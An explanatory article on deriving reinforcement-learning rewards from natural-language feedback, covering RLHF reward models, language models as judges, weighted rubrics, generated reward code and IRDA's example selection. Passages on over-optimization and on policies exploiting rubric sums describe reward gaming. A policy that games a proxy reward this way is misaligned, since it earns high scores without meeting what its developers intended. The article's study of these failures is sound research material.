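# Natural-language feedback as a source of reward signals for training AI models

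## What a reward signal is and what words can add to it

Natural-language feedback is a person's description of what is good or bad about a model's behaviour. It can be a single remark ("too long, and it never answers the question") or a twenty-minute conversation. Reinforcement learning, however, uses a numerical score, called the reward signal, and adjusts the model step by step to behave in ways that earn a higher score. When the score has to come from people, they have mostly supplied it by choosing one answer over another, without explaining why. Now that language models can read comments and apply them to new cases, researchers also try to derive the score from comments.

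### Training on rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over several actions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with the example of a thermostat set to 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more probable, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. A trajectory is a record of one stretch of this behaviour, here a series of temperatures and heater actions. For a language model, a trajectory is usually one complete answer to a prompt, with a single reward for the whole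 answer.

The algorithms that Lambert describes for language models mostly use the advantage, which is how far an answer's reward is above or below the average for answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and they receive rewards of 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the advantages are +0.6, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. The update raises the probability of the first answer and lowers the probabilities of the last two.

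### Why the reward often has to come from people

The thermostat's designer can write the reward in one line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where nobody can. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across the field, designing rewards for complex tasks takes long manual trial and error, and most of the rewards designers write are poor or lead to unintended behaviour.

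People could demonstrate the task instead, but only if they can perform it. Even then, several reward functions can often explain the same demonstration (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*). In mathematics and programming, a checker can sometimes verify the answer automatically, and Lambert treats reinforcement learning on such checks as a separate branch. But no checker exists for questions such as whether a reply to a panicking student is kind, or whether a robot behaves respectfully towards its neighbours.

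Training a policy may take thousands of hours of experience, so people cannot score everything it does. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model to do the scoring, an approach now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, which took them three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on the network's predictions. A model that scores behaviour so that a policy can train towards higher scores is called a reward model. The contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which no one had a reward formula.

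For language models, developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the policy against that reward model. According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released used about 10,000 instruction examples and comparisons on about 100,000 prompts, though the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, reports comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Current recipes have many more stages, and RLHF is one part of them, used largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

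### The conventional reward model

A conventional reward model outputs a number and nothing else. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. To fit it, developers show a person two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and record which one the person prefers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, then connects scores with choices. It assumes that the probability of choosing A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's:

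P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a large gap in A's favour gives a value close to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win. If the person did choose A, the loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, is

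loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is σ(1) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, using the natural log. (*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on preference data, lists 0.3133 for this gap in a table.) If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. Training therefore widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27 if the person chooses A, and narrows it with one of size 0.73 if they choose B. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process, repeated over thousands of pairs, as ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

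Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and loss as any other pair with a difference of 1. A conventional reward model's score therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. This does little harm in training, because the advantage subtracts the prompt's average score, which cancels any constant added to all the scores.

Careless choices do more damage. Under the plain formula, accidentally choosing the lower-scoring option in a pair whose scores differ by 10 produces a loss of about 10, which can outweigh dozens of correct labels. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the difference in scores. The probability of any choice then never falls below 0.05, so the loss for one label never exceeds 3.

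The fitted score is a proxy reward, an easily obtained substitute in training for the judgment that the developers want. Over-optimization is the point in training after which the proxy reward keeps rising but the policy does worse by that judgment. It happens because training moves the policy towards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained, which stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. According to Lambert, the most common safeguard with language models is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

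### What a label leaves out

One comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) stress in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. It carries a full bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. The comparison of the pair above, with its probability of 0.73, carries about 0.84 bits.

The more serious gap is that the label omits the reason for the choice. Suppose A is correct, shorter and more polite than B, which contains an error. The label "A" fits a preference for brevity, courtesy, accuracy or any mixture of them. A conventional reward model can separate these only through further comparisons in which the properties don't all favour the same answer. If courtesy and accuracy always occur together in the data, no number of labels will separate them, and a policy may later earn a high score for courteous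 errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the score as representing whatever aspects of the answers the annotator was using, on the answers in the sample. Those aspects need not be the intended ones. A labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook.

A sentence can name the property that should change. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a person watches a robot arm reach for a spoon and remarks, "move farther from the stove". The remark implies a comparison, since a path farther from the stove would be better than the one just shown. Unlike a comparison alone, it also indicates what most needs to change, which is probably distance from the stove, since the person could have complained about speed or height instead. The training loss has a Bradley-Terry term for each inference. The first ranks the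 improved path above the original, and the second ranks it above the paths that different remarks would have produced. In a study with human subjects, rewards learned from remarks received subjective scores 23.9% higher on average than rewards learned from comparisons, and the method was 11.3% more time-efficient. The time saving is modest, presumably because composing a remark takes longer than clicking.

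The robot could use the remark only because Yang and colleagues had first trained its encoders on pairs of trajectories labelled with sentences describing how the two differed. Without some such link between words and behaviour, a system can't use a comment as feedback.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examines in theory how much comments can reduce the number of attempts a learner needs to find a hidden solution of L reasoning steps, with |S| possible choices at each step. The learner proposes a complete solution, receives feedback and tries again. The paper measures difficulty, roughly, as the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on the earlier ones. The right-hand column below gives this length for five steps with ten choices each, ignoring constant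 factors.

| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Five steps, ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| The correction of that step | L | 5 |
| All the correct steps | constant | 1 |

This puzzle has one right answer, and people's tastes are seldom so neatly structured. The proof also needs conditions that may not hold with a real person. The true account of what the person wants must be among those the learner considers, and the learner must be able to recognise when a comment contradicts an account. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that the true account fits the comments at least as well, on average, as any rival. Someone who gives courtesy as the reason but always chooses the shorter answer breaks that last condition, and the learner then moves quickly toward the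 wrong account.

People also volunteer reasons less often than would be useful for these methods. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which a teacher could send a learner free-form messages. Simple praise or blame appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions of desirable features in 34% and direct orders in 6%. Teachers tended to describe features early on and switch to praise and blame as the learner improved. Praise such as "well done" carries little more information than a label, so a system that depends on reasons will usually have to ask for them.

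### Few labels, disagreement and preferences still in the making

Conventional reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons pooled from many people, and pooling hides disagreement. If six people in ten prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, so A scores about 0.41 higher. A policy trained to raise that score moves towards A for everyone, including the four who prefer B.

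In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a later account of their 2024 project, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) measured how much people disagree when applying a single word. Twenty-one participants judged whether an agent in a small simulated orchard behaved "respectfully" in the same 50 scenes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.336, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For nine other participants, who judged dilemmas for a self-driving car, it was 0.460. Careless labelling also lowers kappa, so the figure alone does not establish that people hold different values. The orchard participants' explanations are better evidence, because they contained twelve distinct features of respectful behaviour and only one pair of participants relied on the same set.

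A separate reward model for each person would avoid the averaging, but it could be trained only on that person's labels. Participants in the orchard study each explained four trajectories to the system. Four choices between A and B are too few to train a neural network to match a person's idea of respect, so the remaining information must come from the explanations and from what a language model has already learned about the words in them.

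Both difficulties presuppose that the person has a preference before anyone asks. Blair and colleagues doubt this, citing Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article in *American Psychologist*, "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" On this view, people in an unfamiliar situation hold general values and work out what those values require only as they judge particular cases, a process psychologists call preference construction. If this view is right, a person's first and fiftieth labels may express different standards, and asking about a feature may change the standard the question was meant to uncover. Several participants in the orchard study began with simple ideas, such as staying within boundaries, and revised them after seeing awkward examples or suggestions from the system. The labels look the same whether such a revision was a considered judgment or an idea borrowed from the system.

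Blair and colleagues designed Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA) with these difficulties in mind. A person names a value, such as respect. The system picks a few trajectories that are as different from one another as possible, and the person says whether the agent behaved respectfully in each, and why. A language model then proposes features that seem to explain the answers, such as the agent staying in its own orchard, and others the person might consider, such as whether it steals apples. The person accepts, rejects or corrects these proposals, and can revise their earlier judgements if they have changed their mind. Next, the system selects the trajectory it is least certain how to classify from a new set, and the person judges it. This repeats until no case falls below a set level of confidence. A language model with the whole conversation in its prompt then scores new behaviour,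 giving 1 if it fits the person's idea of respect and 0 if it does not.

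## Using a language model as the reward function

In IRDA's last step, a language model scores new behaviour from a prompt. This step builds on a method that Kwon, Xie and colleagues tested on small games in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, as the reward function and left the rest of reinforcement learning unchanged. They did not train GPT-3 for the task, so all its information about a person's wishes came from the prompt. Blair and colleagues call this kind of scorer a verbal reward model.

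### The prompt and the training loop

One of the games is a negotiation in which an agent, Alice, and her partner, Bob, divide books, hats and balls between them. A user wants Alice to negotiate in a certain style, such as "versatile". For each judgment, a program joins four pieces of text into one prompt:

1. a description of the task;
2. the user's wishes, as a few examples or a short description;
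3. a record of what the agent has just done;
4. a question asking whether that behaviour fits the user's wishes.

The user writes the second piece of the prompt once, before training starts. Alice then completes a negotiation, and a converter turns the record into text for the third piece. GPT-3 replies to the prompt. A parser, here a few lines of code, searches the reply for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. The training algorithm uses this number as the reward, adjusts Alice and starts the next negotiation. If the reply contains neither word, the loop skips that episode.

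Kwon and colleagues wrote the converter and the parser by hand for each task, so a user who cannot program could say what they wanted but not set up a new task. The task description seems to matter least. In one game, removing it raised the accuracy of GPT-3's rewards by 8% on average with one prompt and lowered it by 4.4% with another.

### One example with an explanation

That game was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player, here the agent, rejects it, both get nothing. Kwon and colleagues invented users with simple rules, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the money, below 60%, or other than exactly half. The prompts never stated the rule. Because the researchers knew it, they could measure labelling accuracy, which is how often GPT-3's reward matched the rule, and agent accuracy,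 which is how often the trained agent followed it.

GPT-3 did about as well as a small neural network when both had the same ten labelled offers and no explanations. Ten examples are enough to find a simple threshold. When GPT-3 had only one offer and a short explanation of its label, it remained accurate, while the network trained on that offer did much worse.

This comparison favours GPT-3, since the network could not read the explanation. A better test keeps the model fixed and removes the explanation from the prompt. Labelling accuracy then fell by 31.67 on average and agent accuracy by 28.8. These are almost certainly percentage points, although the paper prints them with a percent sign, because it uses the same sign elsewhere for plain differences between two accuracies. In this game, one sentence of explanation gave most of the benefit that nine more labels would have given.

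When a goal has a familiar name, the prompt may not need an example. Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 the payoffs of four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked which outcomes satisfied a standard concept such as equality or the greatest total welfare. Its answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 19% when the prompt did not name the concept. Accuracy fell for most concepts when they scrambled which actions led to which payoffs. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included the games in their usual form, in which case its success was partly due to memorization.

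### Negotiating in a chosen style

The negotiation was a harder test because GPT-3 had to judge a whole trajectory of up to 100 steps. Kwon and colleagues defined four negotiating styles for Alice. A versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, a stubborn one keeps repeating the same proposal, a competitive one ends with more points than Bob, and a push-over ends with fewer. Instead of these definitions, GPT-3 received three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label for the style and a short reason. The supervised model, a neural network, was trained on the same three labeled negotiations without the reasons.

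| Averages over the four styles | GPT-3's rewards | Supervised model's rewards | True rule as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy | 90% | 50% | – |
| Agent accuracy | 80% | 33% | 84% |

The supervised model needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to reach GPT-3's labelling accuracy.

For the versatile style, the supervised model labelled negotiations about as accurately as the language model but produced a much worse agent. The supervised model answered "no" 96% of the time. This was often correct, because about 70% of the agent's negotiations were not versatile, but it meant the agent almost never received a reward and so had almost nothing to learn from. A reward model can therefore do fairly well on a set of labels and still be useless for training.

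Kwon and colleagues also varied the prompt for the stubborn style. The original prompt gave 97% labelling accuracy. Accuracy fell to 91% when they replaced "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare word "froward", and to 93% when they used different example negotiations. It fell to 79% when they changed or removed the explanations, so the quality of the explanations mattered more than the choice of examples.

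In a pilot study, ten people each picked a negotiating style, and some made up their own, such as "polite" or "ambitious". Each chose three of ten sample negotiations, said whether Alice showed the style and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with each "yes" and "no" swapped. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the first agent's fit to their style at 3.72 on average and the second's at 1.56. The difference is statistically significant, but an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak baseline. The study shows that the participants' answers moved training in the right direction. It did not include an agent trained only on the "yes" and "no" answers, so we don't know how much the explanations added.

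### Reading the score from probabilities

A one-word reply hides how close the decision was. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. IRDA reads these probabilities directly. Besides the conversation with the user, its prompt holds a description of the environment and the new trajectory drawn in text characters. The system then compares p(1), the probability of the label for aligned behaviour, such as "respectful", with p(0), the probability of the label for misaligned behaviour, such as "disrespectful":

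R = 1 if p(1) > p(0), and R = 0 otherwise

This rule always gives a score, without a search through the reply. But the score is no finer than Kwon and colleagues' score, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 earn the same reward of 1 as probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. IRDA uses the gap between the two probabilities only to choose the next case for the person to judge.

This coarseness limits training that relies on the advantage. If four answers to a prompt receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so both acceptable answers have an advantage of +0.5, even if one is far better. Once the policy writes only acceptable answers, every reward is 1, every advantage is 0, and the policy stops improving.

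Kwon and colleagues listed binary rewards among their method's limitations and suggested using the model's probabilities to make them finer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this by averaging the possible ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most probable one. If a judge gives one answer a 3 with probability 0.1, a 4 with 0.6 and a 5 with 0.3, the score is 4.2. Another answer with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the same ratings scores 3.9, although the most probable rating for both is 4. The method combines two judges and gives more weight to the one whose probabilities are less spread out.

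Finer-grained rewards are not necessarily better. With two labels in particular, the probability measures the model's confidence that the behaviour passes, not how good the behaviour is. A dull answer that clearly does what the user wanted may get a higher p(1) than an excellent but unusual one.

### Rubrics and weighted sums

Another way to get a graded score is to ask several narrow questions and add up the answers. A rubric is a written list of criteria for this purpose. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach a weight w to each criterion. A language model acting as judge sets c to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

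r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics give comparable scores.

One of their medical prompts describes a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. The rubric has seven criteria in four categories, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. A pitfall is a common mistake, and an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding it. Suppose the policy writes two answers. Answer A recommends 150 mEq but barely explains it, while answer B gives a full explanation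 but then recommends 400 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a blood value | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
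| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | **5.3** | **3.4** | **4.3** |

A's reward is 3.4 / 5.3 = 0.64 and B's is 4.3 / 5.3 = 0.81. Training would favour B, which recommends more than twice the reference dose. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics define an essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, but when the reward is a sum, good explanations can make up for B's wrong dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies can learn to exploit such sums.

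Several later methods limit this kind of compensation. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, gives a penalty score to a whole group of criteria if the agent violates a strict one. If a wrong dose counted as a pitfall or as a violation of a strict criterion, B could no longer win on its explanations.

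A summed score also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. An answer that omits the steps of the calculation and one that omits the patient's values both lose 0.7. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the kind that examiners apply to test questions. A criterion counts for more if it sharply separates good answers from bad ones. On the hardest medical and scientific criteria, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than a standard training algorithm. The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which may not hold when a person wants an answer to be both thorough and short.

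Criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). If a judge's graded score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer meets one criterion, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it meets another, the first criterion has four times the influence. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe yes-or-no checklists as easy to combine but coarse, and see descriptions of several levels of quality as a middle ground.

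Gunjal and colleagues also had the judge read the whole rubric, weigh the criteria itself, and give one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than their fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a judge that had no rubric. On a multiple-choice science test, which is scored without a rubric, the gain was up to 7%.

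Part of the benefit probably came from the information in the rubrics rather than their format. Language models wrote most of the rubrics, usually with access to a reference answer. In one comparison on HealthBench, policies scored 23.9% when trained with an unaided judge, 31.7% when the judge saw the reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used rubrics written from the reference answer. Rubrics written without the reference answer led to a score of only 32.0%, and human-written rubrics led to 34.8%. The criteria therefore have to contain knowledge of what a good answer is, whether from an expert or a reference text. Where no reference answer exists, as with respect in the orchard, a person's own comments could supply that knowledge, but these experiments did not test this.

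### Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write a program that does the scoring. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a goal, such as "push the chair to the marked position", and a Python-style description of the robot, the objects and the available measurements. GPT-4 wrote a reward function that returned a number at every time step. The system ran the code and sent any errors back to GPT-4 for correction, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 tasks with robot arms, policies trained on this code matched or beat those trained on experts' code.

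After training, the user watches a video of the result and comments on it. When told to make a four-legged robot lie down, the system trained it to lie with its torso the wrong way up. The user wrote one sentence about the torso, and the system produced new code and a policy that made the robot lie down as intended. In a harder task, stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, though comments helped much less when the first version of the code was poor. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, without looking at the code.

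*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of the commenting with a search. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and measures how well it performs the task. GPT-4 then revises the best function using a summary of how each of its terms changed during training. The researchers repeated this five-round search five times per task, so one task can require up to 400 training runs. They report that the resulting rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, but the task counts in the body of the paper show that this figure includes ties.

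This search needs a numerical measure of success. For cases without one, Ma and colleagues let a person write the summary. They taught a simulated humanoid to run from written comments alone, which asked for a safer and more stable gait. A large majority of 20 users preferred the resulting gait to the automatic version's, although it was a little slower.

### Cost, inspection and what each form misses

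| Form of the score | One judgment requires | A person can inspect | It misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One call to a language model | The prompt and the reply | Differences between two acceptable answers |
| Label probabilities | One call, with access to the probabilities | The prompt and how close the decision was | The same differences, if a rule rounds to 0 or 1 |
| Weighted rubric | Up to one call per criterion | Each criterion, weight and verdict | Qualities that are not on the list |
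| Code | Microseconds of computing | Every term of the formula | Anything without a measurement |

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that a call to GPT-4 costs roughly $0.01 to $0.10 and takes 1 to 10 seconds, while a simple reward function in code takes microseconds. Prices differ for newer models, but the call takes about a million times as long, so code would still be much faster even if models sped up considerably. Training in the Ultimatum Game took 10,000 steps with one offer each. At these rates, judging every offer separately would have cost $100 to $1,000 and taken 3 to 28 hours if the calls were made one after another. Kwon and colleagues instead collected GPT-3's judgments on 50 offers in advance and reused them, which is possible only when the same situations recur.

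Checking each rubric criterion separately requires more calls to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and had an average of 7.5 criteria, so separate checks would take 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 if the judge rated each answer as a whole. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four criteria in one request, and *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a smaller model to imitate a larger judge and check the whole list at once. A rubric may also make a small judge good enough. With a judge of seven billion parameters, Gunjal and colleagues' policies scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a judge twice that size, rubrics added only 0.1 points.

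The forms also differ in how far a person can trace a score. With a yes-or-no reply, the user can read the prompt but cannot see how the model got from it to the verdict. A rubric with separate checks makes the score easier to trace, since a physician could see that answer B got a zero for the dose and disagree with the weight of that check. If the judge weighs the criteria itself, there is no such record of separate scores and weights.

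Code can be fully inspected, but only by people who can read it. Ma and colleagues include a reward function for turning an object in a robot hand. When the object spins faster than a threshold of 0.5, the function subtracts a term named "angular velocity penalty", equal to e^(−5(v − 0.5)), where v is the speed. The penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and 0.007 at a speed of 1.5, so it nearly vanishes at the speeds where it should be largest. A programmer can find this error quickly, but a user who asked for gentle handling and can't read code would see only the reassuring name.

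The main weakness of code is that it can score only what the environment supplies as a variable. Xie and colleagues' functions use quantities such as the position of a cube, which a simulator provides directly. On a real robot, Xie and colleagues needed a depth camera and an image-recognition model to estimate that position. A quality such as kindness has no such variable. A program in *RLAR* (2026) wrote 118 scoring scripts for training language models, of which 102 were rule-based functions and 12 used standard metrics such as word overlap with a reference text. The scripts were checked only to confirm that they ran and returned a number.

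Code can also omit things it could have measured. In a task with a door, the code generated in Xie and colleagues' study left out the final stage, steadying the door. The policy trained with this code learned faster than the one trained with the experts' code and finished the task slightly differently, so its learning curve made the omission look like an improvement. In *medR* (2026), a study of treatment policies for hospital patients, a reward function that GPT-5 wrote for sepsis led to a policy that scored 0.73 for survival but only 0.50 for competence. The researchers attribute the low competence score to inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

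Some recent rubrics use code to score some criteria and a language model to score others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) labels each criterion either as one that code can check against a known target or as a "fuzzy" one that needs a language model. In *RUBAS*, a language model judges whether the agent refused a request, and code checks every other criterion.

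## Choosing which examples a person is asked to judge

A language model that scores behaviour for one person has only a few of that person's judgments in its prompt. In the orchard study, each participant explained four trajectories. IRDA therefore uses active learning, which means it selects the trajectories instead of drawing them at random. IRDA combines two common forms of active learning. Diversity-based sampling picks cases that differ from one another, and uncertainty-based sampling picks the cases the current model is least sure how to classify.

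### Why a few examples have to differ

Suppose the agent stays in its own orchard in all four trajectories. A participant who considers trespassing disrespectful has no occasion to mention it, and may give the same labels as someone who doesn't mind it. Nothing in the labels would lead a language model to propose trespassing as a feature, and if it does so anyway, the labels can't rule that feature out. The same problem arises if the agent trespasses in all four trajectories.

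Random draws often produce such samples. If the agent trespasses in a fraction q of the pool, the chance that four random trajectories include both an agent that trespasses and one that doesn't is

1 − q⁴ − (1 − q)⁴

The chance that a random sample includes at least one trespass is 88% if the agent trespasses in half of the trajectories, 34% if it does so in one in ten, and 8% if it does so in one in fifty. In the last case, it would take 114 random draws to have a 90% chance of seeing a single trespass. People are unlikely to explain that many trajectories, which is a good reason to select them deliberately instead of at random, though the usual selection methods may not work.

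### Diverse examples through clustering

Blair and colleagues start with a pool of more than 1,000 trajectories and turn each one into a list of numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the lists into k groups. It places k provisional centres, assigns each trajectory to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. IRDA then shows the person the trajectory nearest each group's centre.

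Suppose two numbers describe each trajectory: how many steps the agent spends in other orchards and how many pieces of garbage it collects. Six trajectories have the values (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1), (9, 0), (10, 0) and (14, 0). With k = 2, the first three form a group with its centre at (1, 1), and the others form a group with its centre at (11, 0). The person sees the trajectory closest to each centre, which is (1, 1), where the agent mostly stays in its own orchard, and (10, 0), where it often enters other orchards.

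These groups depend on which numbers someone chose beforehand. The two numbers above don't cover apples, so an agent that steals apples could end up in the same group as one that doesn't. IRDA avoids this by recording the whole 6×6 grid at each step. It uses one array each for the positions of the agents, the apples and the garbage, so a 30-step trajectory becomes 3,240 numbers.

But distances between such lists may have little to do with how respectfully the agent behaves. Suppose each array has a 1 wherever there is an object and a 0 everywhere else. If the agent's position in one trajectory is always one square away from its position in another, the two lists differ in 60 places. If a neighbour's apple is missing for the last three steps, only three entries change. The groups will then mostly reflect where the agents walk, and a theft will barely affect them.

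IRDA can miss rare cases even when the numbers reflect them. Ten thefts among 1,000 trajectories will probably not form one of the four groups on their own. They will be at the edge of a larger group, and IRDA shows only the most typical trajectory, the one nearest the group's centre. In the small example, the person never sees the agent that spends 14 steps in other orchards, although a random draw would sometimes include it. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can leave out a behaviour that matters to the person, which is one reason their language model also suggests features the person has not mentioned.

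### Asking about the closest call

In the second stage, IRDA puts the conversation so far into the prompt, and the language model classifies every trajectory in a separate pool. From the two label probabilities, p(1) and p(0), Blair and colleagues calculate the uncertainty:

U = 1 − |p(1) − p(0)|

Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give a U of 0.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9. IRDA asks about the trajectory with the highest U and recalculates U after each answer, until the highest value falls below a set threshold. *ActiveAugment* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, points out that a batch of uncertain cases can consist of near-duplicates. Asking about one case at a time avoids this common problem, since one answer might settle all of them.

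The two probabilities may not add up to 1, because the model may also give some probability to other words. If they are 0.06 and 0.02, U is 0.96, even though one label is three times as probable as the other. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.75 and 0.25, and U drops to 0.5.

A high U can also have two quite different causes. The system may not yet know what this person thinks, or the case may be so balanced that the person would waver too. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, separate the two by keeping many versions of a reward model that are all plausible given the answers so far. They ask the question with the highest expected information gain:

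gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a probability of 0.5 and 0 for certainty. With two versions of the model, the calculation looks like this:

| Probability of "respectful" in the two versions | Average | U | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.71 bits |
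| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0 bits |

An answer would show which version is right in the second row, but not in the first, where both versions predict 50/50 odds. IRDA has only one pair of probabilities for each trajectory, so it can't distinguish these two rows and may ask about a case that the person also finds evenly balanced.

Choosing examples by information gain can require training many large reward models, which takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik instead let one model's parameters vary in a small set of directions, keep a probability distribution over those variations, and draw as many versions of the model from it as they need. In simulated control tasks, this was faster than the other methods they tested, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.9.

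IRDA depends heavily on the language model's calibration. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the label "respectful" for an agent that takes a neighbour's apples. U is then 0.06, so IRDA will not select this case for the person to judge, however strongly they would object. Overconfidence also makes the questioning end early. In Blair and colleagues' 2024 account, the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. This may make the problem worse, because the label's probability then partly reflects how one-sided the written argument is rather than how likely the person is to agree.

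### Tests with examples in a prompt

IRDA's user studies cannot show whether either stage helps. The baseline has no dialogue about features, but its examples were also chosen by IRDA's sampling. Blair and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the baseline used both stages, but their 2024 account of the same studies mentions only the first. If the baseline used only the first stage, part of IRDA's advantage may come from the additional uncertain example. Neither account includes a comparison with random examples.

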